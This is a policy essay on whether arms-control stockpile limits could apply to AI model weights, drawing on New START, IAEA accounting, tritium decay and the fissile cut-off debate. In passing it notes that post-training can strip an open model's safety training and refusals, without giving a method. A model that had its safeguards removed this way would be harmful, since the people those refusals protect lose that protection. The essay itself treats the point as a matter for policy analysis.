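# Copyable AI model weights and the logic of stockpile limits in arms control

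## What model weights are and what stockpile limits assume

In arms control, states, usually rivals, agree to limit the weapons they build, keep or use. Many of the best-known agreements work by counting. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, counted each other's missiles, bombers and warheads. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in the United Nations system that checks civilian nuclear programmes, keep accounts of plutonium and enriched uranium by the kilogram. Some researchers and politicians now want states to agree on limits for artificial intelligence as well. Trained AI models might be the most natural thing to count, but a model is a computer file that anyone who has it can copy almost for free.

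Whether arms control offers a usable precedent here depends on why counting worked for weapons, and on what a trained model actually is.

### How a model comes to exist

Today's chatbots run on neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Software splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network multiplies these lists by large tables of numbers, layer after layer, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The numbers in the tables are the model's weights. Two models of the same design differ only in their weights, so for practical purposes the weights are the model.

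Nobody writes the weights by hand. They come out of training, a computation that starts from random values and corrects them a little at a time. At each step the computer predicts the next token in some real text and measures how wrong the prediction was, a quantity called the loss. It then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger, and shifts the weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

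new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

If a weight is 0.500, the slope is 0.2 and the step size is 0.01, then the new weight is 0.498. Training repeats this update for all the weights over trillions of tokens.

The arithmetic needed for training is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, is six FLOP per weight per token. A model with one trillion weights and ten trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which lowers the figure.) That would take 20,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about five weeks of continuous work.

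The product is small by comparison. If each of the trillion weights takes up one byte, the file is about 1 terabyte, which fits on a storage drive from an ordinary shop. At two bytes per weight, it is 2 terabytes.

Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference. The chips read the weights and do the multiplications, leaving the weights unchanged. When a chatbot seems to remember a user from one week to the next, the software around the model has normally saved some text and fed it back in with the new question. Each answer takes little computation compared with training. Producing a token takes roughly two FLOP per weight, so a 1,000-token answer from the trillion-weight model takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the training run above used as much computation as some 30 billion such answers. The total cost of inference can still be large, because a popular model has many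 users and chips remain scarce.

After pretraining, a model is good at continuing text but little else. A user who types in a question may get back a list of further questions. Developers usually fix this before the model is put to use, through post-training, which is additional training, typically on a smaller scale, that changes what an existing model can do. They may adjust the weights using example answers that people have written. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an update to the weights makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Either method produces a second file of weights, and the developer can keep the first.

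Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so people outside the company that built it can also do post-training, including to remove the safety training that made the model refuse certain requests. This makes a model unusual among manufactured goods, because whoever has it can continue the manufacturing process.

### What an agreement can limit

A weapon has a life that runs from the laboratory to the battlefield, and states have tried to interrupt it at every stage.

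| Stage | An arms control example | Nearest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Biological Weapons Convention (1972): members may not develop germ weapons | Research on new model designs and training methods |
| Testing | Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963): no nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Trial training runs and evaluations of new models |
| Production | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987): the United States and the Soviet Union gave up making ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Training |
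| Stockpiling | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993): members may not keep chemical weapons and must destroy those they have | Holding weights |
| Deployment | New START (2010): at most 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each for the United States and Russia, until the treaty expired in February 2026 | Loading a model onto servers and opening it to users |
| Transfer | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968): the recognised nuclear powers may not hand nuclear weapons to anyone | Sending, selling or publishing weights |
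| Use | Geneva Protocol (1925): no chemical or biological weapons in war | Inference |

Most agreements cover only some of these stages. The Geneva Protocol covered only use, and several of its members entered the Second World War with large, legal stocks of poison gas. New START limited deployed warheads but not those in storage.

Three of the categories matter most for AI. A stockpile limit caps or bans holdings of a countable weapon or material. A production limit restricts making a weapon, its material or its design, which for AI means a rule on training. A use limit restricts what people do with something that already exists, which for AI means a rule on inference.

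### Six assumptions behind counting

Under a stockpile limit, the parties agree on a number and then check it. The number is informative only if the objects being counted behave in six ways. Weapons mostly do, so negotiators rarely had to spell these conditions out.

1. **An item is in one place, and an inspector can count it.** A warhead in a silo in North Dakota is not also on a submarine in the Atlantic. Under New START a Russian inspector could choose an American missile, travel to its base and count the warheads on its front end.

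2. **What a state made must be somewhere.** A kilogram of plutonium that came out of a reactor is now in a store, in a weapon or in the waste, or else somebody can explain where it went. Inspectors exploit this through material accounting, which means checking that what entered a plant equals what left it plus what remains. A plant that starts the year with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should hold 110 kg. If the inspectors find 102 kg, then 8 kg is missing, and 8 kg is the quantity of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

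3. **Use or decay depletes the stock.** A warhead explodes once. It also ages on the shelf. Modern warheads generally contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and half of any quantity of tritium decays in about 12 years. A state that cannot replace its tritium will eventually own warheads that no longer work as designed.

4. **Replacement needs slow, visible production.** A reactor yields very roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat that it sustains for a day. A small 25-megawatt reactor that runs 300 days a year therefore makes about 7 kg annually, a little short of the IAEA's figure for one bomb, and satellites can often see whether it is running.

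5. **Transfer is physical.** To give an ally a kilogram of plutonium, a state has to put the metal in a container and move it, perhaps past border guards with radiation detectors. Afterwards the giver has a kilogram less.

6. **Destruction is lasting, and the owner can demonstrate it.** Suppose technicians take a warhead apart, crush the casing and burn its plutonium as reactor fuel. To get the weapon back, the state must start again with new material, and it could in principle let foreign inspectors follow each step.

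Real weapons meet these conditions imperfectly. Plutonium accounts never quite balance. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a history of the roughly 111 tonnes of plutonium that the country had produced or acquired since the 1940s. The books and the physical inventories differed by 2.8 tonnes. Measurement error and residue in pipes and machinery can explain much of the gap, but at 8 kg per bomb it is equivalent to 350 bombs. Warhead counts could also be nominal. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, though a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles.

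The remaining conditions also have exceptions. Tritium decays quickly, but the main isotope in weapons plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so waiting for a plutonium stock to decay is not practical. Production can be hard to see. Iran built its Fordow uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom and disclosed it in September 2009, when Western governments already knew. Transfers can include information as well as equipment. The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan supplied Libya with bomb design documents as well as centrifuge parts. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles with each other's inspectors present, but the treaty allowed them to remove the nuclear devices first and keep them.

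Arms control survived such errors largely because their size was limited. If a state hides ten warheads, the other side can judge whether ten more would change the outcome of a war. Libya's bomb documents were of little use to it without uranium or plutonium. A file of model weights is already the finished product, and a single undeclared one could be used to run as many copies of the model as the available chips allow.

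### Why the assumptions matter for AI

A common kind of proposal for AI relies on these assumptions by capping training and leaving inference alone. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories asked laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They did not ask anyone to stop running GPT-4. This resembles a production limit, under which states stop making new items but keep the ones they have.

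There is a good case for regulating training rather than inference. The largest training runs are few and conspicuous, and historically they have produced the big jumps in what models can do. A rule on inference would require checking what millions of people ask their computers every day, which is much more intrusive, and it would burden many harmless uses along with the dangerous ones.

A production limit on weapons is much more effective because the other assumptions also hold. Once production stops, the stock cannot grow, and some of it wears out. Model weights do not wear out, and after training stops their owners can still run more copies, let them work longer on each problem, connect them to better tools and do more post-training. (A cap could cover post-training, but smaller runs are harder to detect.) So the disagreement between people who want to limit only training and people who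 also want to limit use is largely about how much more dangerous a fixed set of weights can become after the cap takes effect. A cap on training is mostly sufficient if that danger grows little, but it only delays the problem if modest extra effort can make an acceptable model unacceptable.

Governments have not got as far as choosing between these positions. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)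 reported no details of their contents or when negotiations would start. The two presidents are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, according to The Straits Times in *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

The most specific understanding so far is about how military AI is used. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The summit's written statements do not mention this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

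Washington's firmest measures are unilateral and apply to chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its export rules, which now also restrict Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. Beijing objects to these measures, and in early December a foreign ministry spokesman warned of a "technological iron curtain", Gulf News reported in *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

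## Why counting copies of a model sets no limit

Two of the six assumptions behind stockpile limits concern counting. Each item must be in one place, where an inspector can count it, and whatever a state has made must still be somewhere. Weapons satisfy both because they are what economists call rival goods, which only one party can use at a time. Any number of people can use a non-rival good at once. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) builds a theory of economic growth on this distinction. Its main example of a non-rival good is a design. Engineers may need 10,000 hours to design a disk drive, but a second factory can then build the same drive without repeating those hours. The second factory still needs its own building and workers, which are rival.

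Unlike someone who hands over a warhead, someone who sends a file of model weights still has it afterwards. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying a 1-terabyte file (8 × 10¹² bits) takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If every holder sends one copy to a new computer in each round, ten rounds turn one copy into 1,024 in about two and a quarter hours.

The owner of model weights can still keep others from getting them. Romer treats excludability, the owner's ability to keep others from using a good, as a property separate from rivalry that depends partly on law. Computer code is one of his examples, since an owner can protect it with encryption or with laws against copying. An AI company can exclude others from its weights, which are non-rival, by keeping them on its own servers and selling only the model's answers. Counting works only for rival goods, so an agreement about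 weights has to restrict who can get them instead.

### How New START counted warheads

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) describes how the two sides checked these limits. They exchanged lists of how many warheads were on each missile, and every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left its factory at Votkinsk. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. In up to ten of these, inspectors could count the warheads on a single missile, and the hosts could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still see how many there were.

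The lists fixed what should be on every missile, so even a small sample of ten missiles a year could test the lists as a whole. If one side had secretly overloaded a tenth of its missiles and the other inspected ten at random, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. After two years of inspections it would be 88%.

The count also degraded slowly when cooperation failed. According to the US State Department (2025), Russia stopped facilitating inspections in 2022 and stopped supplying the required notifications and data after it announced its suspension of the treaty in February 2023. American officials still had satellites and other intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) recounts that they judged Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number at times.

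Even before the treaty expired in February 2026, its ceiling was less strict than it appeared because it did not count stored warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of stored weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. If both countries filled every missile and bomber, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. That is a large increase, but each side could estimate it in advance and plan for it.

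Because the numbers were roughly right, the ratio between them was also meaningful. In the first data exchange in 2011, the United States declared 1,800 deployed warheads and Russia 1,537, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*, so the American force was about 17% larger. Ratios still shape the diplomacy. China has somewhat more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Taejun Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda* (2026). Beijing insists that the other two make substantial cuts before it accepts any limits, and the three leaders announced none when they met in Shenzhen in November. China's position makes sense only because it could not close an eight-to-one gap overnight.

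### How inspectors balance plutonium accounts

Nuclear material is harder to count than missiles because much of it is powder, liquid or gas, so inspectors balance accounts instead. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the equation:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If an empty store takes in 1,000 kg of plutonium over a year, ships nothing and holds 992 kg at the end, then 8 kg is unaccounted for.

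The IAEA calls its threshold for nuclear material a significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Its glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount for which nobody can rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. The amount includes an allowance for manufacturing losses, so it is neither a critical mass nor the least that a skilled bomb-maker would need. George Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. He argues that if the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money.

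Whether a missing 8 kg is alarming depends on how precisely the plant can measure its material and how much it handles. If the combined measurement error (one standard deviation) is 0.1%, it amounts to 1 kg in a plant that handles one tonne a year, and a gap of 8 kg there is almost certainly real. In a plant that handles ten tonnes a year, the same percentage is 10 kg, so a gap of 8 kg is unremarkable. The IAEA therefore also relies on seals and surveillance. A store of sealed, individually numbered items is easier to check because the unaccounted amount should be exactly zero.

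A more serious weakness of accounting is that it covers only the material and plants that a state declares. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker found that inspections designed around declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite them. But all of the secret weapons programmes he counts came to light or ended before producing a weapon, and governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq. Inspectors now follow up tips from intelligence agencies and can more easily ask to see suspicious sites. These methods work because a secret enrichment plant needs a building, equipment, staff and supplies.

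### The same checks applied to weights

Suppose two states agree to hold no more than ten copies each of some powerful model, and an inspector finds one copy in a data centre. If she had found a missile, she would know that it was nowhere else, and she could tick its identifier off a list. With the model, she learns only that at least one copy exists. There could be nine others or thousands, and any of them could be on a drive in a desk drawer. Serial numbers would not help, because anyone who copies the file also copies the serial number, or can delete it.

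Random sampling doesn't help her either. The 65% chance of catching an overloaded missile came from choosing at random among a known set of missiles, most of which satellites could see. She can choose at random among a model's declared copies, but she is worried about the undeclared ones.

The accounting equation fails the first time model weights are transferred. Suppose data centre A holds one copy and sends it to data centre B. A's books show an opening stock of one, no receipts and one shipment, so nothing should remain. The inspector still finds one copy there, and the figure for material unaccounted for is therefore minus one. The IAEA's glossary calls a negative figure a gain of material. Such a figure would suggest a measurement error in a plutonium store, but with weights it occurs at every transfer.

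Now suppose an employee at A copies the file onto a private drive and takes it home. The opening stock was one, the books show no shipments, and the inspector finds one copy, so the account balances. The equation can detect a theft of plutonium because the thief leaves less behind. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so no balance can reveal the theft.

A state could also cheat by exploiting the timing of inspections. The IAEA guards against borrowing, in which a state moves plutonium from another plant to fill a gap while inspectors are present. Under a ceiling on copies, a state would instead remove its excess before the inspectors arrived. If it had 100 copies, it could delete 90 on the morning of the visit and restore them within an hour of the inspectors leaving, since four rounds of doubling would turn the remaining 10 into 160.

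The IAEA plans its inspections partly around how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into bomb components. That would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium still in used reactor fuel, and inspectors can aim to raise the alarm within that time. A new copy of a model is complete as soon as the transfer ends, so inspectors would have no similar period in which to detect it.

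The ratio between two states' copies can change quickly. If one state has 1,000 copies and the other has 10, the smaller holder could double its copies seven times in about an hour and a half and have 1,280. The number of copies also does not measure power, because running them requires chips. A state with ten copies and many chips can do more than one with a thousand copies and few chips. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026), software "leaves nothing to weigh or count".

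### None, a closed list or no limit

A state that may hold one copy of a model can make a thousand within hours, so a limit of one copy permits almost the same thing as a limit of a thousand. Only three rules seem meaningful: nobody may hold the model, only holders on a closed list may, or anyone may.

A total ban on a model sets a real limit because any copy violates it. An inspector who finds one copy has proved a violation, whereas under a limit of ten she would have to find eleven. A ban also leaves no one with a legitimate reason to keep the file on a server or employ people who work with it, so lawful possession can't be used to hide illegal copies. However, a ban does not make hidden copies easier to find, and states that gave up a model would also face the problem of proving that they had deleted it.

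A closed list names the holders and lets each make as many copies as it likes. Anyone who finds the weights anywhere else has found a breach. If the rule instead allowed any five holders, someone who found the weights in a sixth company's data centre would have to know about the other five to be sure of a breach. Arms control has used named lists before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships that its parties had to scrap. *If Anyone Builds It*, the website accompanying a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI, cites the naval list as a precedent in the notes to its draft AI treaty.

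The list of holders depends entirely on excludability, and so on the holders' security and their willingness not to share. It also does little to restrain rivals who are both on it. If the United States and China each have the weights of the same model, the list may keep the weights from third parties, but it does not restrain either state in its dealings with the other.

The number of sites that store the weights does matter for security. Suppose that each site has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 5% with five sites and about 63% with 100. Rivals could sensibly agree to keep the number of sites low if both feared that terrorists might get hold of the file. Such a limit would reduce the risk of theft, but it would not reduce the holder's own power. It would also have to be largely self-enforcing, which might be tolerable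 because a holder who breaks it mainly endangers its own secret.

Encryption offers a better counterexample to the claim that counting copies sets no limit. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only chips containing a secret key can run them. A stolen copy of the encrypted file would be useless without one of these chips, and the number of usable copies could never exceed the number of chips. The weights would in effect become rival goods, because running them would require a physical object, and a ceiling on the number of such chips would be a meaningful limit. But the developer normally has the unencrypted weights at the end of training, and keeping a single unencrypted copy would defeat the arrangement. An opposing state would have to trust that nobody had kept one. The claim therefore holds for ordinary files, while for encrypted files the meaningful number is the count of chips.

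States could also cap the number of different models, with no limit on copies of each. A cap of three frontier models per country, for example, would be a real restriction if the parties could agree on what counts as one model.

### What counts as the same model

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long, which serves as a fingerprint. Two different files practically never produce the same fingerprint, so an inspector could reliably recognise an exact copy by computing the fingerprint of a file in a data centre and comparing it with one in a treaty register.

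Even a slight change to a model's weights defeats fingerprinting. If post-training moves a single weight from 0.500 to 0.498, the new fingerprint has no visible relation to the old one. An owner can also change the fingerprint without training. The order of the units within a layer of a neural network is usually arbitrary, so swapping two of them, along with their weights, gives a different file that behaves the same way. A layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orderings. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two also changes the fingerprint, often with little effect on the model's answers.

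Fingerprints are still useful when the owner wants inspectors to recognise the model, for example to show that a data centre is running the version it declared. But a limit on models would have to deal with owners who want to disguise their models, and fingerprints are useless against them.

A treaty could instead count two models as the same if their weights are close enough. Light post-training usually shifts most weights only a little, so an inspector with both files could measure the difference and apply a threshold. The inspector would need full access to the weights, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and would have to detect tricks such as reordering them. The size of the change is also a poor guide to the danger. A small adjustment can remove a model's refusals, while long, harmless training on medical records might move the weights much further.

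Defining a model by its behaviour has the opposite problem. Post-training is meant to change behaviour, so a retrained model may fail any test of sameness because it has become more dangerous. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage, by measuring neutrons from outside, as Help Net Security recounts. Weights give off no comparable signal of what a model will do.

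The most promising definition is by descent, so that any model made by further training of a listed model counts as that model. In principle, this covers retraining, reordering the weights and changing their format. It is also fairly close to how treaties treat weapons, since a battleship with new guns still counts as the same battleship. But retraining, unlike refitting a ship, leaves the old version intact beside the new one, so a cap of three models could cover three families, each containing hundreds of quite different models. Proving descent would also require training records, which the suspect keeps. Drafters would have to decide whether descent includes distillation, in which developers train a new model on an old one's answers, since the result may share none of the old model's weights.

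The article on training in the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It limits computation, which largely avoids the question of whether two files are the same model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and would require reports on training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would have to measure how much computing a run used, which is easier than deciding whether two files match. The parties would still need a rule for when several small runs on one model count as a single large one.

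### Bomb designs are copyable too

One objection is that warheads are also built from designs, which are non-rival goods in Romer's sense. Libya received its bomb documents from the Khan network without anyone else losing them. On this view, warheads and AI models both combine something copyable with something scarce, and they differ only in degree.

The objection is largely right, but the difference in degree is large. A state with a bomb design still needs several kilograms of plutonium, or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium, for each warhead, as well as specialised workshops and some confidence that an untested design will work. Someone with a model's weights needs chips, which companies sell and rent for many ordinary purposes and which can be used for other work when the model stops running.

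Few states have nuclear weapons partly because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make, though treaties and alliances have also helped. Physicists such as Niels Bohr and Robert Oppenheimer expected bombs to spread along with nuclear knowledge, according to CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023). President Truman and many of his aides thought the Soviet Union would need decades to build a bomb, and it tested one in 1949. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although the basic principles have been public for generations.

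The objection also supports the argument against counting copies. No arms control treaty has limited the number of copies of a bomb design, and such a limit would make no sense. Governments instead restrict who can have the designs by keeping them secret, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help other states build a bomb. Inspectors count plutonium rather than copies of designs.

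## Weights are not used up or worn out

The third assumption behind stockpile limits is that a stock shrinks when nobody adds to it. Weapons stocks shrink for several reasons, which people who compare models with weapons often fail to distinguish. Some weapons are used up, like the 288 Tomahawk cruise missiles the US Navy fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Some decay, as the tritium in warheads does. Others become obsolete when somebody builds something better. After Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, every older battleship, including Britain's own, was worth much less in a fight, although none of them had physically changed.

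Running a model leaves its weights unchanged, so use does not deplete them, although a particular method of attack can stop working. If an attacker uses a model to break into a bank through a software flaw, the bank may fix the flaw, but the attacker can use the same model to look for another.

Physical decay affects only the objects that store the weights. Hard drives in large data centres fail at a rate of very roughly 1.5% a year. Suppose an owner keeps the file on three drives and replaces any failed ones at the end of each year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.015³, or about three in a million. The owner can use a fingerprint to check whether a copy has become corrupted, and restore it from a good one. Chips wear out too, but a new chip can run old weights.

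Weights do become obsolete. A company's best model often looks second-rate within a year or two, and companies withdraw old models partly because few customers still want them. But weights lose value only in comparison with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-4, run from its March 2023 weights, can still do everything it could do then.

### The tritium proposal

Arms controllers once proposed relying on the radioactive decay of tritium to reduce nuclear arsenals. Most modern warheads have a little tritium gas inside their plutonium core. As the core begins to explode, the tritium fuses with another form of hydrogen and releases a burst of neutrons, which split many more plutonium atoms before the core flies apart. In a 2020 commentary for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Robert Kelley gave the example of Britain's Trident warhead, which yields about 100 kilotons as designed but 0.3 kilotons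 if its first stage has no tritium.

By 1988 the United States had shut down all its plants for making tritium, plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and they needed extensive repairs. J. Carson Mark, a former director of the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and colleagues proposed in the journal *Science* that Washington and Moscow should both give up making tritium. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so the fraction left after t years is

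0.5^(t / 12.3)

which means a loss of about 5.5% a year. The warheads would not all weaken together. The owner would take tritium out of some of them to refill the rest, so the number at full strength would fall in step with the tritium. The table shows what happens to 10,000 warheads if the owner has no reserve, alongside the main isotope of weapons plutonium and a set of trained models whose owners keep backups.

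| Years after production stops | Tritium left | Warheads it can keep at full strength | Plutonium-239 left | Trained models left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 9,450 | 99.997% | 100% |
| 5 | 75% | 7,540 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 12.3 | 50% | 5,000 | 99.96% | 100% |
| 25 | 24% | 2,440 | 99.93% | 100% |

Mark thought tritium's decay would give negotiators a "built-in deadline", according to Smith (1989) in the Washington Post article *Groups Urge Nuclear Arms Control By Limiting Production of Materials*. The two governments would still have to decide which weapons to retire, but they could not delay for long. A workshop took up the idea, and the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Tritium Factor* describes the workshop's subject as whether the superpowers could make steady cuts at the rate tritium decays.

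Decay also limits how much a state gains by hoarding before the rule takes effect. A state that began with twice the tritium its warheads needed could keep them all working for 12.3 years, and one with four times as much could do so for 24.6 years. Each further doubling adds another 12.3 years but takes twice as much extra tritium as the last. Kelley argues that secret stockpiling is therefore pointless. Hoarding models is much more rewarding, because a company that finishes a stronger model the week before a cap on training begins can keep it indefinitely, as can anyone who hides a copy. Negotiations over a cap could therefore set off a rush of training runs.

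### Why the proposal failed

The tritium proposal divided people who otherwise agreed about nuclear weapons. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Federation of American Scientists supported an end to plutonium production but opposed the tritium cut-off, because it might not affect American and Soviet weapons equally. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory objected that a state could design warheads that needed little or no tritium, or secretly make small but militarily useful amounts in power station and ship reactors. If each warhead contains about four grams, a common outside estimate, 500 warheads lose only about 110 grams a year to decay.

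Linton Brooks, then on the staff of the National Security Council, called the idea "a technical solution to a political problem". It would force cuts whether or not they made the United States safer. The 1989 Los Angeles Times opinion piece *To Be Flexible on Arms, Reactors Must Be Reopened* went further, accusing groups that opposed new reactors of calling, in effect, for unilateral disarmament.

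Even so, the United States made no new tritium from 1988 to about 2003, and refilled its warheads with tritium from retired ones, according to Loy's *Tritium Matters* (2024), a history of the material. GAO's *Nuclear Materials* (1993), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, says the government planned to cut its arsenal by about 75% from 1988 levels. A quarter of the warheads need a quarter of the tritium, so by the formula above the 1988 supply would last two half-lives, until about 2012. The report also gives 2012, although the Department of Energy later revised the date to 2008 and then to about 2005. A civilian power plant in Tennessee now makes the tritium.

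So Washington and Moscow negotiated the cuts for reasons other than decay, and the cuts made the decay tolerable. When Washington needed tritium again, it made some. This supports Brooks, since decay restrains only a state that has already agreed not to replace what it loses. It also shows why Mark's idea was attractive. An agreement of that kind would have become stricter every year without renegotiation, whereas a cap on training stays equally strict over time.

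Later versions of the proposal differed on whether states should be allowed to replace tritium lost to decay. Kalinowski and Colschen (1995), in *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation*, wanted to include tritium in a wider ban on making weapons materials. Loy reports that Kalinowski thought a permanent freeze unrealistic, because states might need fresh supplies after some decades. Under his scheme, they could eventually make enough to replace what had decayed, but not enough to enlarge their arsenals. Kelley preferred the full freeze, but he conceded that India and Pakistan would be hard to persuade and might have weapons that use no tritium.

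### The fissile cut-off and existing stocks

Fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) is a closer match for model weights because it barely decays. Every nuclear weapon needs one or the other, so ending their production would set an ultimate limit on the number of weapons, as Albright, Levi and von Hippel (1985) explained. But the existing material would remain, leaving stockpiles that Kelley's SIPRI commentary describes as "frozen at high levels".

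The United States proposed a cut-off repeatedly from the mid-1950s to the end of the 1960s. The Soviet Union refused, and pointed out that the Americans had a much larger stockpile and more production capacity than they needed. A cut-off would have preserved that lead. American interest faded once better satellites made it possible to count missiles, bombers and submarines directly.

When the idea of a cut-off returned in the late 1980s, existing stocks were just as important. Smith reported that US officials acknowledged having enough plutonium, in storage and in outmoded weapons, for thousands of new warheads. They worried about later shortages, but a cut-off would have had little immediate effect. Similarly, a model's owner can make new versions by post-training existing weights.

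In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a body of states in Geneva, agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. The mandate came from a report by the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon, who had found the members divided over whether a treaty should also cover past production. All of them accepted the mandate because his report let every delegation raise the matter in the negotiations, but the disagreement over past production remained unresolved.

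Even the treaty's name is in dispute. *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, a page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, notes that states that want to include existing stocks tend to call it a Fissile Material Treaty, while those that want only a production ban usually add "cut-off". Pakistan has been the main obstacle. It has less fissile material than India and argues that banning only future production would make India's advantage permanent, much the same argument Moscow made against Washington. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so a single member can stop it. In 2009 its members agreed on a programme of work that included negotiating the treaty, but Pakistan then blocked its implementation.

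The talks have still not begun. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026) reprints a March 2022 decision in which the Conference acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" over starting any negotiations. At this year's meetings, according to the Pakistani think tank CISS (2026), the American representative criticised China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers without a moratorium on making fissile material for weapons. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* reports that the five-yearly conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without an agreed document on 22 May 2026, for the third time in a row, mainly because of disagreements over Iran.

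Even without a treaty, four of the five recognised nuclear powers have stopped making fissile material for weapons. They could stop because they already had more than they needed. India and Pakistan are still producing it. States with large stocks have found it easiest to stop voluntarily, and they would also gain the most from a treaty requiring every state to stop at the same time.

### Models that a training cap would exempt

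A cap on training raises the same problem. Suppose one country's best model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train and another's took 10²⁶. If both accept a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP on new runs, both keep their existing models, and the first country keeps a lead that the second can no longer close by training a larger model. The second country has the same reason to refuse as Pakistan. The first may sincerely believe the rule is equal, since the ceiling is the same for both.

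The exemption can cover models trained with far more computation than new ones may use. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 20 times what the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty would allow for a new model. Unless another article covered them, existing models would be the most powerful in the world for as long as the ceiling held and training methods did not improve much.

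A rule based on ability would have the same gap if it applied only to training. Baker gives the example of a rule requiring developers to stop training a large model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level. The rule would not affect a model that passed that level a month before it took effect and was no longer in training.

Negotiators could exempt existing models, as a simple cap does. They could also register the exempted models and forbid further training on them, so that the models stay as they are. They could restrict the use of the strongest models or require owners to delete them, though deletion is hard to prove. The debate over fissile material includes similar options, such as rules under which a state declares part of its stock surplus and may never return it to weapons.

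A state with a better model could let a rival use it and still keep everything it had, whereas equalizing plutonium stockpiles would require the state with more to give some up or let its rival make more. The state could share the model's weights, or keep them and sell or give the rival access to the model's answers. Sharing might make a cap fairer, but it would also let more states use the same dangerous abilities. A rival that had only access would have to trust that the access would continue and that the owner could not read its questions.

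### Software flaws as a kind of decay

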